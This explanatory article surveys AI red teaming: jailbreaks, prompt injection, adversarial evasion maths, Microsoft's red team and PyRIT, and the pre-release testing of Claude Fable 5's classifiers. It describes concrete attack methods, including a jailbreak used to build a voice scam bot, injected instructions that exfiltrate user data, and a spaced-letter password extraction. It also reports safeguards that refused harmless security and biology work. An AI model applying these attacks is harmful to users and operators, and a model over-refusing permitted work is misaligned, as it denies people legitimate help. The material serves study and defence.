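# Red teaming of frontier AI models: jailbreak tests of language models and evasion tests of vision systems

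## What a red team tests and how an assessment is run

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find weaknesses that a real adversary could use. The red team is a group of people or sometimes a set of programs. It works with the consent of the system's owner, or in the public interest when outside researchers act on their own. In AI, the target can range from a chatbot that a company is about to release to the software that reads road signs for a car. The red team tries to make the system fail, records how it failed, and passes the findings to people who can fix it.

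*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. In a penetration test, which is a similar exercise, hired hackers break into a computer system with the owner's permission and usually with the defenders' knowledge. A security red team may also deceive staff or enter the building, and the defenders get no warning.

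Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The term's meaning narrowed as AI companies adopted it. A military red team questions a plan before anyone carries it out, whereas AI companies mostly test a model they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues object to this narrowing. They want red teams to ask much earlier whether a problem needs AI at all, and to examine how a model interacts with its users and with other software. Their working definition of current practice is structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer.

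### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A large language model produces text in reply to a text input, the prompt. It learns from an enormous body of writing, some of it dangerous, so developers put safeguards around it. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines these as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. They come in layers:

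- Refusal training adjusts the model itself, so that it declines certain requests.
- Safety classifiers are separate models that read the request, the answer or both, and block what they judge dangerous.
- Account controls determine who may use the system and let the company shut a user out.
- Monitoring searches the record of use for signs of misuse, often after the fact.

An attacker has to get past every layer of defense. If the attacker gets the model to answer but a classifier blocks the answer, the attack has failed.

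A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model give help that its safeguards should block. For example, a bookshop might train its chat assistant never to reveal how a detective story ends. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for an ending outright. The customer then asks for a short scene in which two train passengers argue about the last chapter, and the assistant writes one that reveals the murderer. This attack gets past the refusal training, and if the shop also runs a safety classifier, it has to get past that too. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain, which here would mean nearly every detective story in the shop. Testers set different thresholds for "most", so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak means little without the threshold.

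*Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that the model reads. Suppose a reviewer on the bookshop's site adds a line telling any AI system to recommend the reviewer's own novel. When another customer asks for a summary of the reviews, the assistant ends it with a plug for that novel. The victim is the customer, and the attacker never opened the chat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, and its broader term "prompt injection" also covers users who type overriding instructions themselves. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one that SQL injection has exploited in databases for decades. Refusal training gives little protection, because recommending a novel is harmless and the shop wants the assistant to do it. The layer under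 attack is whatever the application's builder has put between trusted instructions and untrusted text, along with any limits on what the assistant may do unsupervised.

*Evasion attacks* are older than jailbreaks and mostly concern models that sort inputs into classes. The attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it, and the altered input is called an *adversarial example*. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, and an image classifier labelled the result a gibbon. (The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the pictures.) Attackers can also alter physical objects, such as road signs. An evasion attack targets the model's trained decision directly and has no refusal to overcome. But safety classifiers also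 sort inputs into classes, so evasion can form part of a jailbreak.

### Evasion as a search

Let f be a classifier that assigns a label to an image x, where x is a long list of pixel values. An evasion attack looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i.

The bound e is meant to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing. Without it, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could just replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label t and requires f(x + d) = t.

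This line of work predates modern neural networks. NIST begins its history with a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and continues with two groups who showed in 2004 that adversarial examples exist for the simple classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. They altered a varied set of correctly recognised photographs so that AlexNet, a prominent image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They found an adversarial example close to every sample they studied, for every network.

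On images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small neural networks to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same networks. A tester who only adds random noise could therefore conclude that a model is robust when an attacker who searches for adversarial changes would make it fail every time.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between models. Images built to fool one of these two networks fooled the other 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%. Some examples also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images. An attacker can therefore develop adversarial images on their own model and try them on someone else's.

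Why do such tiny changes work? Early guesses blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, and their argument needs only a linear classifier, the simplest kind there is. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds everything up and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who may move each input by at most e should raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, each by the full e. Every one of these moves pushes the score the same way, so the total shift is

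e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or e times n times the mean absolute weight. The bound e does not grow with the number of inputs, but the shift does.

Some plausible numbers show the size of the effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Take a mean absolute weight of 0.01, and let e be 2/255, two steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The absolute weights then sum to about 1,505, and the shift is 1,505 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of −5 means a probability of 0.7%. Add 11.8 and the probability is 99.9%. (On a real image the shift would be somewhat smaller, because a pixel that is already fully black or white can move in only one direction. Smaller weights would reduce it in proportion.)

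The same arithmetic explains why noise is harmless. If each input moves by e in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. When every weight is 0.01 in size, the typical shift is only about 0.03, nearly 400 times less than the attacker achieves with changes of the same size.

Designers make deep networks behave in nearly linear ways because this makes them easier to train, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected the trick to work on them too. They replaced the weights with the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would grow if each input value rose slightly, and moved every input value by e in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, and it needs only one backward pass through the network. On handwritten digits with e = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits legible, it made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered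 images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%. But the defended network still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. More than ten years later, the problem remains largely open even in this well-defined form, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on attacks against machine learning. The linear account has not settled the theoretical question either, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent contribution to it.

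### A jailbreak as the same search

A jailbreak fits the same mould with two substitutions. Let M be the whole system, safeguards included, and let q be a request that it should refuse. The attacker looks for a prompt p such that

J(q, M(p)) = 1,

where J is a judge, human or machine, that returns 1 if the answer really helps with q and 0 otherwise. For a universal jailbreak the attacker needs a single rewriting rule T, such that J(q, M(T(q))) = 1 for a stated share of all the requests q in a domain.

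Jailbreak tests of language models have no natural equivalent of the bound e, which limits how far an attacker may change an image. Rando and colleagues explain that the right answer for an image depends on the input, so it makes sense to require that the altered image stay close to the original. Harmful help from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt looks like, so attackers may use role-play, very long inputs or strings of gibberish. This makes the search space effectively infinite. It is also hard to search, because text consists of separate symbols and the gradient gives much less guidance than it does with pixels. Rando and colleagues judge that skilled people still find worse failures in language models than automated search does, while the opposite is true for images.

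The other substitution causes as much trouble. Checking whether f(x + d) differs from f(x) only requires comparing two labels, but J has to decide what counts as harmful help. A careless judge will accept some worthless attacks, such as one where the user asks the model to repeat a dangerous text the user already has. Many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the content is useless. People without the relevant expertise are not reliably better, because they cannot tell whether technical instructions would work.

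### What the attackers know

NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. In *white-box* testing, the attacker has full knowledge, including the model's architecture and parameters. The linear example requires white-box access because the attacker must know the sign of every weight. In *black-box* testing, the attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, as an ordinary customer does, and knows little or nothing else. *Gray-box* testing is anything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

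Black-box tests are closer to what most real attackers face, but white-box tests are still useful because they show the worst case. Attackers who can't see inside the model can sometimes come close to that worst case, either by building examples on a substitute model that also work on the target or by sending many queries and tracking how the output changes. For a chatbot, access also includes which safeguards are running. The owner can give testers a version with the safety classifiers switched off so they can see how well refusal training works alone.

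An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs or revises in response to the particular defence in place. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and it wants new defences to be tested against strong adaptive attacks from the start. Replaying last year's jailbreaks against this year's classifier mainly tests whether the developer has addressed attacks that were already known.

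### From threat model to retest

Several organizations have written procedures for red teaming. Japan AISI, a government institute, published its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in 2025. The most recent is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on October 20 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security. Its eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when a draft went out for public comment in July.

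Planning starts with a *threat model*, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they are able to do. The shop might worry about a customer who wants vouchers without buying anything, and about a reviewer who plants instructions. The shop also has to define what would count as failure. In UK AISI's five-step process for testing misuse safeguards, developers begin by stating the requirements that their safeguards should meet. Each requirement should be specific enough for a red team to try to break, such as "No customer without a purchase can obtain a voucher" rather than "The assistant is safe".

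The *scope* then sets out which models, tools and languages the team will test, and rules of engagement put some things off limits, such as real customers' data. (In OWASP's separate guide, *AI security testing*, objectives and scope come before threats.) The scope should name the exact version of the system. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update many commercial models without announcement, which can leave outsiders unsure what they tested. The plan also sets the level of access and the *time budget*, in hours of work or number of queries. Both belong in the final report, because finding nothing after an afternoon in the public chat window is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after a month with the model's weights.

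The attack begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers learn what they can about the target. The way an assistant words its refusals, for example, may reveal which family of models it runs on. The testers then map every route by which text can reach the model, which for the bookshop means the chat box, the reviews and perhaps the order database. Next they try jailbreaks and injections, revising them as defences respond. An *agent*, a language model that can take actions through software tools, may do more harm than giving a single bad answer. The persistence phase in NeuralTrust's description therefore covers whether a compromise can outlast the chat session, by corrupting the agent's memory or tools, and whether the attacker can push the system into actions it should not be able to take. A planted review that makes the bookshop's assistant recommend a novel once is a nuisance, but the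 harm is more serious if the assistant stores the instruction and goes on to give vouchers to everyone. The impact assessment has to measure how far the damage reaches.

*Judging* turns the transcripts into results, usually summarized as the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated scoring rule. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate can change from one session to the next and depends heavily on whether the test prompts suit the application, so percentages alone are a poor way to compare systems. The rate can also mislead if the automated judge and the shop's output filter are similar models, because they will miss the same harmful answers and the filter will look nearly perfect.

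A useful *report* lets somebody else reproduce each failure and ranks the failures by severity. The owner then makes the *fix*, which may mean more refusal training, a better classifier or simply removing the assistant's power to issue vouchers. It is easy to do too little in the *retest*. Replaying the original prompt shows only that the exact wording no longer works, so the testers should also try variations. They should send ordinary requests too, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass any test of harmlessness but be useless to customers. Under the draft OWASP manual, each confirmed attack also goes into a set of regression tests that run whenever the developers change the software. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance without tracking, repair and verification.

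### Benchmarks and capability evaluations

A *system card*, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, often includes benchmark results alongside red teaming. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run in the same way on every model. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow models to be compared, but the tasks don't change in response to what the model does. A red team can try another approach when one fails, so it is better at finding unknown weaknesses, but its results are harder to compare. In a review of earlier work, Srivastava and colleagues list this difference between benchmarks and red teaming among the lessons that Microsoft drew from testing 100 of its own products.

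A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. For misuse, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* frames the question as how far AI can meaningfully assist people in causing harm, and it prioritises chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Testers may prefer a model that never refuses, because refusals would hide the ability they are trying to measure. A red team working on safeguards assumes the model has the ability and tests whether an outsider can get past the safeguards to use it.

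How serious a jailbreak is depends on what the model can do. A jailbreak that extracts chemistry advice from a weak model may yield nothing beyond a school textbook, while the same technique on a much more capable model could be an emergency. Red teaming also overlaps with benchmarking. Once an attack is added to the regression tests, it becomes a benchmark item, useful for checking whether an old hole has reopened but not for finding new ones.

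## Microsoft's in-house red team and its first hundred products

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. At first the team looked for ordinary security holes and tried evasion attacks on the classifiers of the time. Its work grew as Microsoft put language models into more of its software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned. Between 2021 and October 2024, it ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%. (A plugin connects a model to another program, and "copilot" is Microsoft's word for an AI assistant inside a product.) About three quarters of the products were therefore software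 built around a model, which explains much of the team's advice.

The team looks for security harms, such as stolen data and hijacked accounts, and safety harms, which come from what the model produces, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Most of its work in 2021 was on security, but safety has taken up a larger share since. The team finds weaknesses but leaves each product's developers to fix them.

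### The threat-model scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues break every attack into the same five parts. One of their case studies, in which the team tried to build an automated scammer, shows how the parts fit together.

- The *system* is the model or application under test, here a state-of-the-art language model that the paper does not name.
- The *actor* is the person whom the red team imitates, here a scammer.
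- The *tactics, techniques and procedures* describe the attack at three levels of detail. A tactic is a stage of the attack, a technique is a method for completing that stage, and a procedure is the list of steps that somebody would need to repeat it. The scammer first had to reach the model, which the team did through the ordinary interface for developers, and then had to get past its defences, which took a jailbreak. The team's prompt assured the model that nobody would come to harm and described ways of persuading people. The team then connected the model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, so that a victim could simply talk to it.
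- The *weakness* is whatever made the attack possible, here insufficient safety training.
- The *impact* is the harm that follows, such as a victim losing money or having their identity stolen.

Where possible, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. This makes it easier to compare findings from very different products.

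The scam case showed that the pieces work together, but not how many people would fall for the result, since the team reported no trial on people who could have been deceived. The entry under "impact" is therefore a forecast, unlike the entry under "weakness", which records something the team observed.

The actor need not be an attacker. Another case study examined how chatbots respond to users in distress, when a bad answer could do serious harm.

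Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planning an operation around it first. The team asks what could go wrong in the real world, then works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The answer depends partly on where the system is used. The same language model poses much more risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps people write stories. It also depends on what the model can do. For example, an attacker might encode a request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text. A large model may decode the request and comply, but a small one may be unable to decode it, so testing the small one this way would probably waste time. More capable models can be easier to attack in other ways too. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which makes a model more useful but may also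 make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Simple attacks on whole systems

Gradient-based attacks, like the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, usually need full access to the model and a lot of computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well in their operations, and sometimes better. Handwritten jailbreaks worked on a wide range of models. One of these, Crescendo, approaches the forbidden subject gradually over several turns of conversation. Writing the request on an image got past one vision-language model's refusals.

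Real attackers seem to have reached the same conclusion. The paper cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that were probably designed to fool a phishing detector, a classifier that looks for fake pages built to steal passwords. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping images, masking parts of them and stretching company logos. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate much more widely on internet forums than the gibberish strings that gradient searches produce.

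This is good evidence about where a company with limited time should start, but weaker evidence about how a model would hold up against the best possible attack, because the paper doesn't report a comparison of the two approaches on the same products. A developer who wants to know the worst case still has a reason to use gradient-based attacks.

Some of the worst weaknesses were outside the models. One application that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video files. According to Microsoft's summary of the paper, the old version allowed *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker tricks a company's server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. The attacker only had to upload a malicious video file. Requests from the company's own server can reach internal resources that are closed to the public, and the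 attacker could use them to gain greater privileges on the system. Sending prompts to the language model would not reveal this flaw. In the five-part scheme, the weakness is the old software component and the impact is unauthorized access.

Other attacks combined flaws in the model with flaws in the software around it. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of the application's internal functions. It then planted instructions in material the model would read, leading it to write a script that called those functions and, when run, sent out private user data. Because each step built on the previous one, a tester who scored individual answers for harmful content might have seen nothing alarming until the last step.

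### How PyRIT automates an attack

With so many products to test, the team could no longer do everything by hand. It turned a collection of one-off scripts into PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, and released it as open-source software. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe how it runs an attack over several turns:

1. A person writes an objective, such as getting the bookshop's assistant to reveal how a detective story ends.
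2. The *attacker model*, a separate language model, writes a prompt to achieve it.
3. *Converters* change the form of the prompt. Some replace letters with digits or encode the text in Morse code, some use a language model to translate or rephrase it, and others turn it into speech or an image.
4. The *target*, which is the system under test, receives the converted prompt and replies.
5. The *scorer* decides whether the reply meets the objective. It can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model.
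6. If the attack failed, the attacker model uses the record of the conversation to write a new prompt.

This is the jailbreak search from earlier, run in a loop. As before, let q be the forbidden request, M the system and J the judge. Let A be the attacker model, C the chain of converters and h the record of the conversation so far. Turn k then consists of

pₖ = C(A(q, hₖ₋₁)), rₖ = M(pₖ), sₖ = J(q, rₖ),

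where p is the prompt, r is the reply and s is the score. The attack has succeeded once sₖ = 1. (If the target remembers earlier turns, rₖ depends on those as well.) PyRIT stores each prompt both before and after conversion, because otherwise it could be hard to tell later what a garbled message had asked for.

A target in PyRIT can be something other than a language model, such as a storage account. Microsoft explains in the tool's documentation that a tester can test prompt injection by sending a poisoned document to the account and then querying the model that reads from it.

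Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The game has ten levels, each with more defences than the last. With GPT-4o as the attacker model, PyRIT found the passwords for the first four levels. In one successful attempt, the attacker model pretended that the wizard's friends were in terrible danger and asked for the secret word with spaces between the letters.

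But the attacker model's strategy came from a human, who had instructed it to sound distressed, mention Gandalf's allies and ask for the letters to be spaced out. So the experiment is decent evidence that PyRIT can carry out a human's idea and produce variations on it, but not that it can replace the human. Gandalf was also a convenient target, because it kept no record of earlier exchanges while PyRIT kept them all, and because a password is either right or wrong.

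The main advantage of automation is coverage. Suppose a tester has 50 forbidden requests and ten converters. Using the converters one at a time or in ordered pairs gives 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 ways to transform each request, for a total of 5,000 prompts. Models don't always answer the same way twice, so the tester sends each prompt five times and gets 25,000 replies. Reading them all at one per minute would take more than 400 hours.

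An automated scorer can read the replies much faster, but its mistakes can distort the measured success rate. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast episode about the tool, warns that a scorer with 80% accuracy can give false confidence. If 500 of the 25,000 replies are harmful, the true success rate is 2%. A scorer that is right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies would flag 400 of the 500 harmful replies and 4,900 of the 24,500 harmless ones. The measured success rate would be about 21%, roughly ten times the true rate.

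PyRIT's users can reduce this problem by combining scorers, for instance by counting an attack as successful only if one scorer finds that the reply is not a refusal and another finds violent content. If the two scorers each had 80% accuracy and made independent errors, they would flag 320 harmful replies and 980 harmless ones, but miss 180 harmful ones. A person could check the 1,300 flagged replies in about 22 hours. If the scorers tended to make the same mistakes, they would miss fewer harmful replies but flag more harmless ones, up to 4,900.

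Human review also requires people with the right knowledge and skills. Microsoft considers language models able to recognize hate speech or explicit sexual content but less reliable in specialized areas such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. Reviewers also need cultural knowledge to judge harm in another culture and emotional intelligence to judge replies to people in distress. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) later described research by the company that found significant validity gaps in commonly used red-teaming metrics and in evaluations where one AI system judges another. The researchers concluded that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

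### More operations, new tools and outside help

The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, which Microsoft describes as a 1.5-fold increase on the previous year. That is more than Bullwinkel and colleagues counted for the whole period from 2021 to October 2024. (The company's figures don't always agree. Lopez Munoz and colleagues were already writing of more than 100 operations in October 2024, perhaps because they were counting products.)

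Even so, the team can test only a small part of what Microsoft releases. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. If each red team operation covered two of these, the team would still test less than a tenth of them in a year. For the rest, Microsoft has to rely mostly on the product teams' own assessments and on standardized automated tests.

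The newer tools are mainly for agents. In May 2026 the red team released RAMPART, which Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes as a way to turn red-team findings and real incidents into repeatable tests. RAMPART builds on PyRIT. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, it runs the tests automatically whenever developers change the code. ASSERT followed in June. It generates test cases from a written policy for an agent and scores how well the agent complies.

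Microsoft has published little about how its products perform on such tests. One example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage a user's calendar. The red team helped identify the agent's main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the product team then ran the evaluations. Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance", but does not give an attack success rate or say what the resistance was higher than. After Copilot's release, external researchers discovered that an attacker could use it to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

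Microsoft now says it needs outside help. Over the past year it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons. On July 27, 2026, it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Microsoft explained in the announcement that many of the most serious failures take specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge to find, and that no single internal team has all of it.

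The first part of EXTRA is a set of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, and the second is a network of specialists who can join red-teaming operations directly. The gifts come without conditions, so Microsoft can't require the labs to test its products or deliver particular results. This protects the labs' independence, but it also means the gifts don't guarantee any additional testing.

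The gifts are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000. The specialist network may matter more for Microsoft's own products, depending on how much access its members get and how often the company calls on them.

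### What red teamers say about the work

Everyone who wrote the paper on the first hundred products worked for Microsoft. The paper describes several failures in detail, but it doesn't report how many the team found in total, how long a typical operation took or how many weaknesses the developers fixed. Interviews with red teamers at other organizations can't supply those figures, but they show what tends to go wrong in this kind of work.

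Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year of experience. Of the 15 whose workplaces the paper gives, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. The sample is small and young, and was recruited through social networks and personal referrals, so it can't show how common a problem is across the industry.

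For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to make a model misbehave. These datasets largely determine what an automated test can find, so a model can pass without being checked for kinds of harm the dataset leaves out.

Both studies suggest that much of the scope is set before testing starts. Two of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that what they tested depended on a client's needs or on tasks their organization assigned, such as checking whether a client's social media bot would spread misinformation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that professional background also affects the scope. Some practitioners treat red teaming as open-ended exploration and others as sorting outputs into categories. A tester with a fixed list of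 categories is less likely to notice a harm that isn't on it.

Deadlines can narrow the work further. Ali and colleagues, whose research Ren and colleagues draw on, found that people working on responsible AI struggled to prioritize ethics under pressure to launch a product. They also found that reorganizations broke up working relationships and that raising a concern could be personally risky. Ren and colleagues warn that under such conditions red teaming can turn into a formality, in which people put their effort into following the procedure rather than finding problems. They identify organizational resistance and inertia as reasons red teaming falls short.

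The strongest common finding is that red teams pay too little attention to users. Ren and colleagues found that subtle risks to vulnerable people often went unnoticed until after release, and that red teams lacked methods centred on users. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in interviews that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who was using the model, the setting and the kind of interaction. Some harms emerge only over a long conversation, or in a language or culture that the testers don't know, so a dataset of single English prompts will miss them however large it is.

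In theory, Microsoft's scheme does better than this, since its actor can be an ordinary user and its planning starts with real-world harm. But most of its detailed vocabulary comes from catalogues of deliberate attacks, and a scammer's techniques are much easier to list than the ways a lonely person might ask for advice, so a team using the scheme could still spend nearly all its time on attackers.

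Ren and colleagues recommend combining red teaming with user research throughout development. Microsoft did some of this for Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. Before release, the product team carried out targeted red teaming, and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in evaluations alongside members of the public. The team also did user research with people from different socioeconomic backgrounds. The first release, in May 2026, was open only to selected adults in the United States, to match the group the team had studied.

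## How Claude Fable 5's safeguards were tested before release

When Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it published far more detailed test results than Microsoft does. In April it had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released a public version less than three months later. The case for the public release rested on new safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes who attacked them beforehand and how far the attackers got.

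### One model in two versions

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, and at launch only vetted partners who defend important software could use it. Anyone can use Fable 5, but it has extra classifiers that check for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor.

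When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies the user. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up the same fallback.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 only makes sense if that model is much less dangerous than Fable 5. In one test, each model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into a working *exploit*, code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so an attacker diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 loses most of this ability.

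The cybersecurity classifier works in two stages. First, a *probe* screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the values it computes while processing text). It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the system on harmful exchanges, versions of those exchanges altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these would allow large-scale abuse.

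On ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs, so the figure shows how much of exploit writing the classifiers cover but doesn't measure how well they resist an adversary.

### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking. A simplified model shows what this buys. Suppose a classifier gives each conversation x a danger score s(x) and blocks it when s(x) ≥ t. An attacker disguises a harmful request, which lowers its score by d, and gets through if

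s(x) − d < t.

If the developer lowers the threshold from t to t − m, where m is the safety margin, the attacker needs a disguise that lowers the score by a further m. But the classifier then also blocks every harmless conversation with a score between t − m and t.

Anthropic's launch post said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both real attacks and false alarms, but most of the flagged sessions must be harmless unless attackers make up a surprisingly large share of Fable 5's users. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 at launch, so biologists would have run into the safeguards far more often than the average suggests. Security professionals quickly complained. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, saying that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".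 Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

The card also reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of a set of sensitive but harmless requests when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives a model. This much more favorable figure probably leaves out most of the harmless requests affected by the margin, since a request that Opus 4.8 answers would presumably not count as a refusal.

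Mowshowitz's blog post about the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the fallback to Opus 4.8. It argues that users who resent the fallback are comparing Fable 5 with an unrestricted Mythos 5 that Anthropic was never going to sell them, when their real alternative was Opus 4.8 all the time instead of about 5% of the time. That seems right as a defence of the launch, but it gives no reason to think the safety margin had to be so wide. Anthropic later narrowed part of that margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on August 7 that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

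### Constitutional classifiers

The design builds on a defence that Anthropic published early in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes training one classifier to read users' prompts and another to read the model's answers. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single technique to get answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

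But that prototype refused far too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The researchers built a more practical version, which reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed for each answer.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a classifier-protected model online for a week and invited the public to jailbreak it. Four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful attacks included using ciphers, role-play, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

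The version that withstood the bounty had a very large safety margin, and testers broke a more usable successor within days. The two tests also differed in their questions and number of participants, so the margin may not explain all of the difference in results. A later design, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), introduced the low-compute probe as a first stage, which cut the extra computation to around 1%. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow this two-stage pattern.

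### What the attackers had to do

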